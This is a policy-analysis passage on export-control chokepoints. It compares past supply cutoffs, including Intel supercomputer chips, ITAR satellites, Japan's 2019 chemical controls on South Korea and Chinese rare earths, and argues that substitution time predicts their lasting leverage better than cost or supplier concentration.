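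Components are harder to control in other ways, though. Many are small, which makes shipments harder to track, and some have ordinary industrial uses, which makes a narrow rule harder to write. A ban would also give Chinese component makers the guaranteed customers that earlier controls gave Chinese toolmakers. One executive told Nikkei Asia that there are already Chinese versions of every foreign tool, material and component you could think of, though Nikkei's industry sources acknowledge that these may not last as long or work as well. For the best optics, which are difficult to make, this difference in quality could persist for years, but simpler parts are probably much easier to replace.

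A licence requirement would also do little to stop trade in parts their makers no longer control. If Zeiss really sells lithography optics only to ASML, the Zeiss lenses reportedly in Chinese scanners probably came from old machines or through intermediaries, and Germany could not stop that trade just by refusing Zeiss permission to sell to China.

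## How the criteria fare in earlier supply cutoffs

Nobody will know for years whether China can replace ASML's scanners, but we can check the four criteria against the results of several earlier cutoffs. The scores below are rough judgements of each item when the controls began, and the last column gives the result you would expect from those scores.

| Item and date of controls | Physical | Cost to develop and make | Tacit know-how | Supplier concentration | Expected result |
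|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial satellites, 1999 | Yes | High | High | Moderate | Buyers go to Europe |
| Rare earths, 2010 and 2025 | Yes | Low to medium | Medium | High | Replacement within a few years |
| Intel server processors, 2015 | Yes | High | High | High | Lasting leverage |
| EUV photoresists, 2019 | Yes | Medium | High | High | Lasting leverage |
| Hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | Yes | Low | Medium | Medium | Replacement within a few years |
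| Fluorinated polyimide, 2019 | Yes | Medium | Medium | High | Slower replacement than for hydrogen fluoride |
| Gallium and germanium, 2023 | Yes | Low | Low | High | Quick replacement |

### Intel processors and the wrong supercomputer

In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi processors to certain Chinese supercomputer projects. Intel applied and the department refused, as the company confirmed to The Register (2015). On 18 February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) blacklisted China's National University of Defense Technology and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The bureau believed their Tianhe computers were helping with nuclear weapons work.

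These processors score high on every criterion. Intel made them in its own advanced fabs after decades of practice, and the other obvious suppliers were also American. Yet on 20 June 2016 the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese computer with Chinese processors, took first place in the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. According to *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (Feldman, 2016), it ran the ranking's standard test at 93 petaflops (93 quadrillion calculations a second), about three times the speed of the previous leader, Tianhe-2.

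The export block on Intel chips came in 2014 and 2015 and affected a computer other than TaihuLight. Flynn, who like many others tells this story as a warning against chip controls, dates the block to 2016 and says the chips were meant for TaihuLight. TaihuLight was already due to get Chinese chips, so Feldman thinks the embargo probably did not affect its timing. Its processor came from a line that had powered another Chinese supercomputer in 2011. The Wuxi centre that houses TaihuLight was not on the 2015 blacklist, and the United States added it only in April 2021 (Federal Register 2021).

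Tianhe-2 was the computer cut off from new Intel chips. TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* describes a plan to double its peak performance to 110 petaflops during 2015 using more Intel parts. The upgraded machine did not appear in the ranking until June 2018, with a peak of about 100 petaflops and Chinese Matrix-2000 accelerators alongside its old Xeons. The substitution therefore took about three years, rather than the sixteen months between the blacklisting and TaihuLight's debut.

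Three years is still much less than one would expect from the scores. One reason is that the university needed a chip for only one computer and a narrow range of scientific work, so it did not have to compete with Intel, sell the chip to anyone else or make a profit. The controls also largely did not restrict China's access to chipmaking. Flynn notes that TaihuLight's processors may have come from a fab with imported machines.

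The Chinese computers fell short of American ones in some ways. TaihuLight was about nine times as fast as Japan's K computer but had slightly less memory, at about 1.3 petabytes. But three scientific programs running on TaihuLight were finalists for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, so it was useful for scientific work as well as for speed rankings.

### Satellites without American parts

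The satellite controls began with a failed Chinese rocket launch in 1996, which destroyed an American-built satellite. American companies helped investigate the failure, and members of Congress feared that the companies' advice would also improve China's missiles. A 1998 law put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules for exporting weapons. From 1999, even a European satellite with an American part needed US government permission to go to China.

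The criteria predict that restricting the supply of complete satellites would work badly, since European companies could build them and their governments did not impose the same rules. American components were a stronger chokepoint because European satellite makers used them too.

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite, meaning it had no parts controlled by American arms-export rules. A Chinese rocket launched the first in April 2005. American companies' share of the world satellite manufacturing market fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. In a survey led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, companies blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that the controls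 did not protect national security, because buyers could get equivalent satellites elsewhere. It also concluded that the controls had encouraged foreign companies to drop American suppliers.

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, argues that this account exaggerates the damage. The American share was back near its old level by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, with the controls still in force. The dot-com crash also bankrupted several American satellite operators just as the rules tightened. And the industry records revenue in the year of launch, often three or more years after the order, so some of the revenue in the "before" figures comes from orders placed during an earlier period of strict controls.

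The "ITAR-free" satellites also contained American parts. State Department investigators found that several American suppliers, including Aeroflex, had sold components for the best-selling model without the required licences. By 2013 its maker, then called Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned the product line. If Hoffner is right, the Europeans could easily replace the American companies that assembled satellites but not all the companies that made the parts, which is roughly what the criteria predict.

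In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites to a less strict export list but kept the ban on sales to China. A single specially designed American connector can still bring a European satellite under that ban. According to CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, foreign companies still advertise "ITAR-free" as a selling point of their space products.

China meanwhile learned to build its own satellites. Its first large modern communications satellite, launched in 2006, failed in orbit when its solar panels did not open. MERICS (2026), a German research institute on China, counts 178 low-orbit satellites launched for China's Guowang internet network by January 2026, including 24 for testing, and 108 for a second network, SpaceSail. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* concludes that the American controls delayed rivals but could not keep them out permanently, and that such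 controls work better when suppliers are concentrated in a few places. The length of the delay is hard to estimate because China would have needed years to build this industry anyway.

### Three chemicals for South Korea

Japan's 2019 controls come closest to a fair comparison, because one government restricted three items for one buyer on the same day. From 4 July, Japanese companies needed a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, certain photoresists or fluorinated polyimide. Officials could take up to 90 days to review an application. Japan cited security concerns, but most South Koreans saw the controls as retaliation for court rulings on forced labour during Japan's colonial rule.

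Chipmakers use very pure hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean wafers. Fluorinated polyimide is a tough, clear film for flexible screens. The photoresists were mainly for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which Samsung had just started using in production.

Japan never completely cut off all three. It approved a first shipment of photoresist in early August and eased the rules for photoresists in December. The supply of hydrogen fluoride was interrupted the most. Japan's recorded exports of it to South Korea fell to zero in August, and Japan did not approve exports of the liquid form until November. South Korean chipmakers used their stocks, looked for other suppliers and kept their fabs running.

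Of the materials Japan restricted, South Korea replaced hydrogen fluoride fastest. The basic chemical is cheap and widely available, but removing nearly all the impurities is difficult. A South Korean company, Soulbrain, already knew how to do this and was expanding its plant. In January 2020 the South Korean government announced that Soulbrain could supply most of the country's demand for the high-purity liquid. Japanese producers lost long-standing customers. According to South Korean trade figures, Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42 percent in 2018 to about 8 percent in 2022.

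Photoresists were much harder to replace. Japan's share of South Korean imports fell only from about 93 percent to 77 percent over the same period, though these figures are imperfect because they include ordinary photoresists that Japan had not restricted. Some of the apparent replacements still relied on Japanese companies. Samsung bought EUV photoresist from a Belgian venture partly owned by Japan's JSR, and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, also Japanese, made more of its photoresist in South Korea. The American company DuPont announced a South Korean plant in 2020, and South Korea's Dongjin Semichem later supplied Samsung with some EUV photoresist.

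Published import figures for fluorinated polyimide disagree too much to be useful, probably because some include other plastics. Two South Korean companies, Kolon Industries and SKC, could already make similar films. Samsung also designed around the material by using very thin glass in the folding phone it launched in February 2020.

Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after relations with a new South Korean government improved. The comparison supports the know-how criterion, because South Korea made the least progress on photoresists, the item that depended most on unwritten skill. But Japan was also lenient over photoresists, which gave South Korean companies less reason to replace them. Longer and stricter controls might have produced faster progress.

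### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China's minerals are the hardest case for the criteria. Under the criteria, a Chinese refusal to sell them should soon lose its effect, because they cost far less than the products made with them and other countries have produced them before.

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry, and several are used in strong, heat-resistant magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. China first used them as leverage in September 2010, when Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands. Traders reported that Chinese customs had stopped shipments to Japan, and Japan released the captain the same month. China denied ordering a halt, and trade data do not clearly show that shipments stopped completely, so it is unclear how much the threat mattered.

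At the time China mined about 97 percent of the world's rare earths, and it had just cut its export quotas to all countries. The prices of some elements rose about tenfold by mid-2011, then collapsed as users learned to use less and other suppliers expanded. A Japanese trading house and a state agency invested $250 million in Lynas, an Australian mining company. China's share of Japan's rare earths eventually fell from around 90 percent to around 60 percent. China ended its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

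By the mid-2010s this looked like a clear example of a chokepoint that weakened once a government used it. Then on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced large new tariffs, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it was short of magnets.

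The United States then made concessions. In July it withdrew its new licence requirement for EDA software. In October China announced much broader controls, including some on foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths, but suspended them for a year after a summit at the end of the month. The United States in turn suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended the entity list to companies at least half-owned by listed ones.

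Both governments also wanted relief from tariffs, so minerals were not the only pressure on them. Withdrawing the software rule only returned American policy to where it had been in May. The Affiliates Rule is better evidence of leverage, because the United States had introduced it in September for its own reasons and gave it up within six weeks.

#### How a cheap input gained leverage

The chokepoint for rare earths is mainly in processing. They occur in the same ores and are so chemically similar that a plant may need hundreds of successive steps to separate them. China refines a larger share of the world's supply than it mines, and its refining share is more than 90 percent, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Processing is also the bottleneck for gallium, a by-product of aluminium ores, and germanium, which producers recover mostly from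 zinc ores and coal.

A low price makes buyers more vulnerable in one respect. Suppose a $40,000 car contains $100 worth of magnets. Even a tenfold rise in their price would make the car only about 2 percent more expensive to build, so the carmaker has little reason in normal times to pay for a second supplier. But if the magnets don't arrive, the carmaker can't finish the car and the sale is delayed.

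The small size of the market also deters new producers. A separation plant costs little compared with a fab, but Chinese companies can cut their prices as soon as it opens. The American company Molycorp reopened a Californian mine after the 2010 scare, then went bankrupt in 2015 when prices fell. The cost criterion doesn't account for this risk because it measures only how much an entrant must spend. How much of that money the entrant can expect to recover is more relevant.

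A government can solve the price problem by guaranteeing sales. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which now runs the Californian mine, and promised it a minimum price for ten years. MP's large new magnet factory was not due to open until 2028. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that replacing Chinese supplies for missile guidance will take years, and expects China's leverage to constrain American policy for a decade. Triolo is a critic of American export controls and blames them for pushing Beijing to build its own system, but the long construction times support the claim that replacement will take years.

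The difference between 2010 and 2025 is partly due to the choice of target. In 2010 the reported halt affected only one country, lasted about two months and covered rare earths in general, including the plentiful lighter ones that a new mine could supply. In 2025 China concentrated on scarcer elements, such as dysprosium and terbium, that hardly anyone else could separate. Licences also let officials ask what each buyer would do with the material, and increase or reduce supplies as negotiations went on.

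Gallium and germanium show that supplier concentration alone does not make a robust chokepoint. China began requiring licences to export both metals in August 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after new American chip controls. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban could reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, about 0.01 percent. American buyers could also get some material through third countries. The ban probably strengthened China's bargaining position somewhat in 2025, but the magnet shortage was much more visible.

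#### The suspensions of 2026

China extended both suspensions, which were due to end in November 2026, by two months. The suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth controls now runs until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027.

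Exporters still need licences for the seven rare earths that China began controlling in April 2025. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China also still bans exports of goods with military uses to the American armed forces. It quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, calling the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". Global Rift describes the extension as a reminder that China can cut supplies whenever it wants.

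Short extensions keep up the pressure while the two governments negotiate a longer trade deal. They also give American companies time and good reason to build up stocks. But if the deal succeeds and cheap Chinese supplies return permanently, new producers could face the same fall in prices that ruined Molycorp.

### Time as a rival criterion

Every item in these cases was physical, so they do not test tangibility. Supplier concentration affected how much a control hurt at first. The satellite controls were weak from the start because Europe could sell to China, while carmakers had almost no other source of certain magnets. But concentration was a poor predictor of how long the effect would last.

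Cost was the worst predictor of the results. Intel's processors came from one of the most expensive industries in the world, but China replaced them in one important use within about three years. Rare earths are cheap, yet China could still use them as leverage 15 years after it first did so. Tacit know-how was a better predictor, particularly of why South Korea replaced hydrogen fluoride before photoresist, but on its own it would not have predicted the Intel result.

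The time a buyer needs to get enough of an adequate substitute explains more. It also matters how long the buyer can wait:

Period of greatest leverage = time to build a substitute − time that reserves last

If South Korea had three months' stock of hydrogen fluoride and needed nine months to replace Japanese supply, Japan would have had about six months of strong leverage. The scanners a fab already owns count as a very large reserve.

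| Item | Time from first control to substitute |
|---|---|
| Liquid hydrogen fluoride | About six months to announced supplies for most of South Korea's demand |
| Processors for Tianhe-2 | About three years |
| EUV photoresists | Only partly replaced when Japan lifted its controls after almost four years |
| Dysprosium | More than 14 years until Lynas separated its first batch, in May 2025 |

Substitution time is a useful criterion only if someone can estimate it before the cutoff. Otherwise the criterion is circular, because a robust chokepoint is by definition one that lasts. Such estimates are sometimes possible. Engineers know roughly how long a plant takes to build and how long customers need to test its product, and it is usually possible to find out whether anyone outside the group refusing to sell already makes a similar product. In South Korea, Soulbrain's existing plant suggested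 that hydrogen fluoride could be replaced quickly, while EUV photoresist had no comparable domestic supplier.

The estimate also has to allow for whether the buyer will keep trying. Chemists have understood how to separate dysprosium for decades, but the effort took 14 years because buyers lost interest when China resumed sales and prices fell. Xia Gang predicted that customers would likewise wait out a short ban on EDA software. China's effort to replace foreign chipmaking equipment is different because the state has funded it for more than a decade, even when foreign machines were available.

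Four episodes are too few to rank the criteria with much confidence. The three Japanese chemicals are not independent cases, and South Korea was a friendly country that could expect the dispute to end. The episodes are also famous, partly because people have used them to argue about export controls. A cutoff that quietly worked, or that the buyer hardly noticed, is less likely to become a standard example. The scores are also open to hindsight bias, since it is easy to judge that an item needed little know-how after learning that someone replaced it.

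A better test would start with a complete list of controlled items and score them on the criteria before looking at the results. The 59 controlled product categories that Liu and colleagues studied could serve as that list, but researchers would need to know when Chinese companies began making an adequate version of each.
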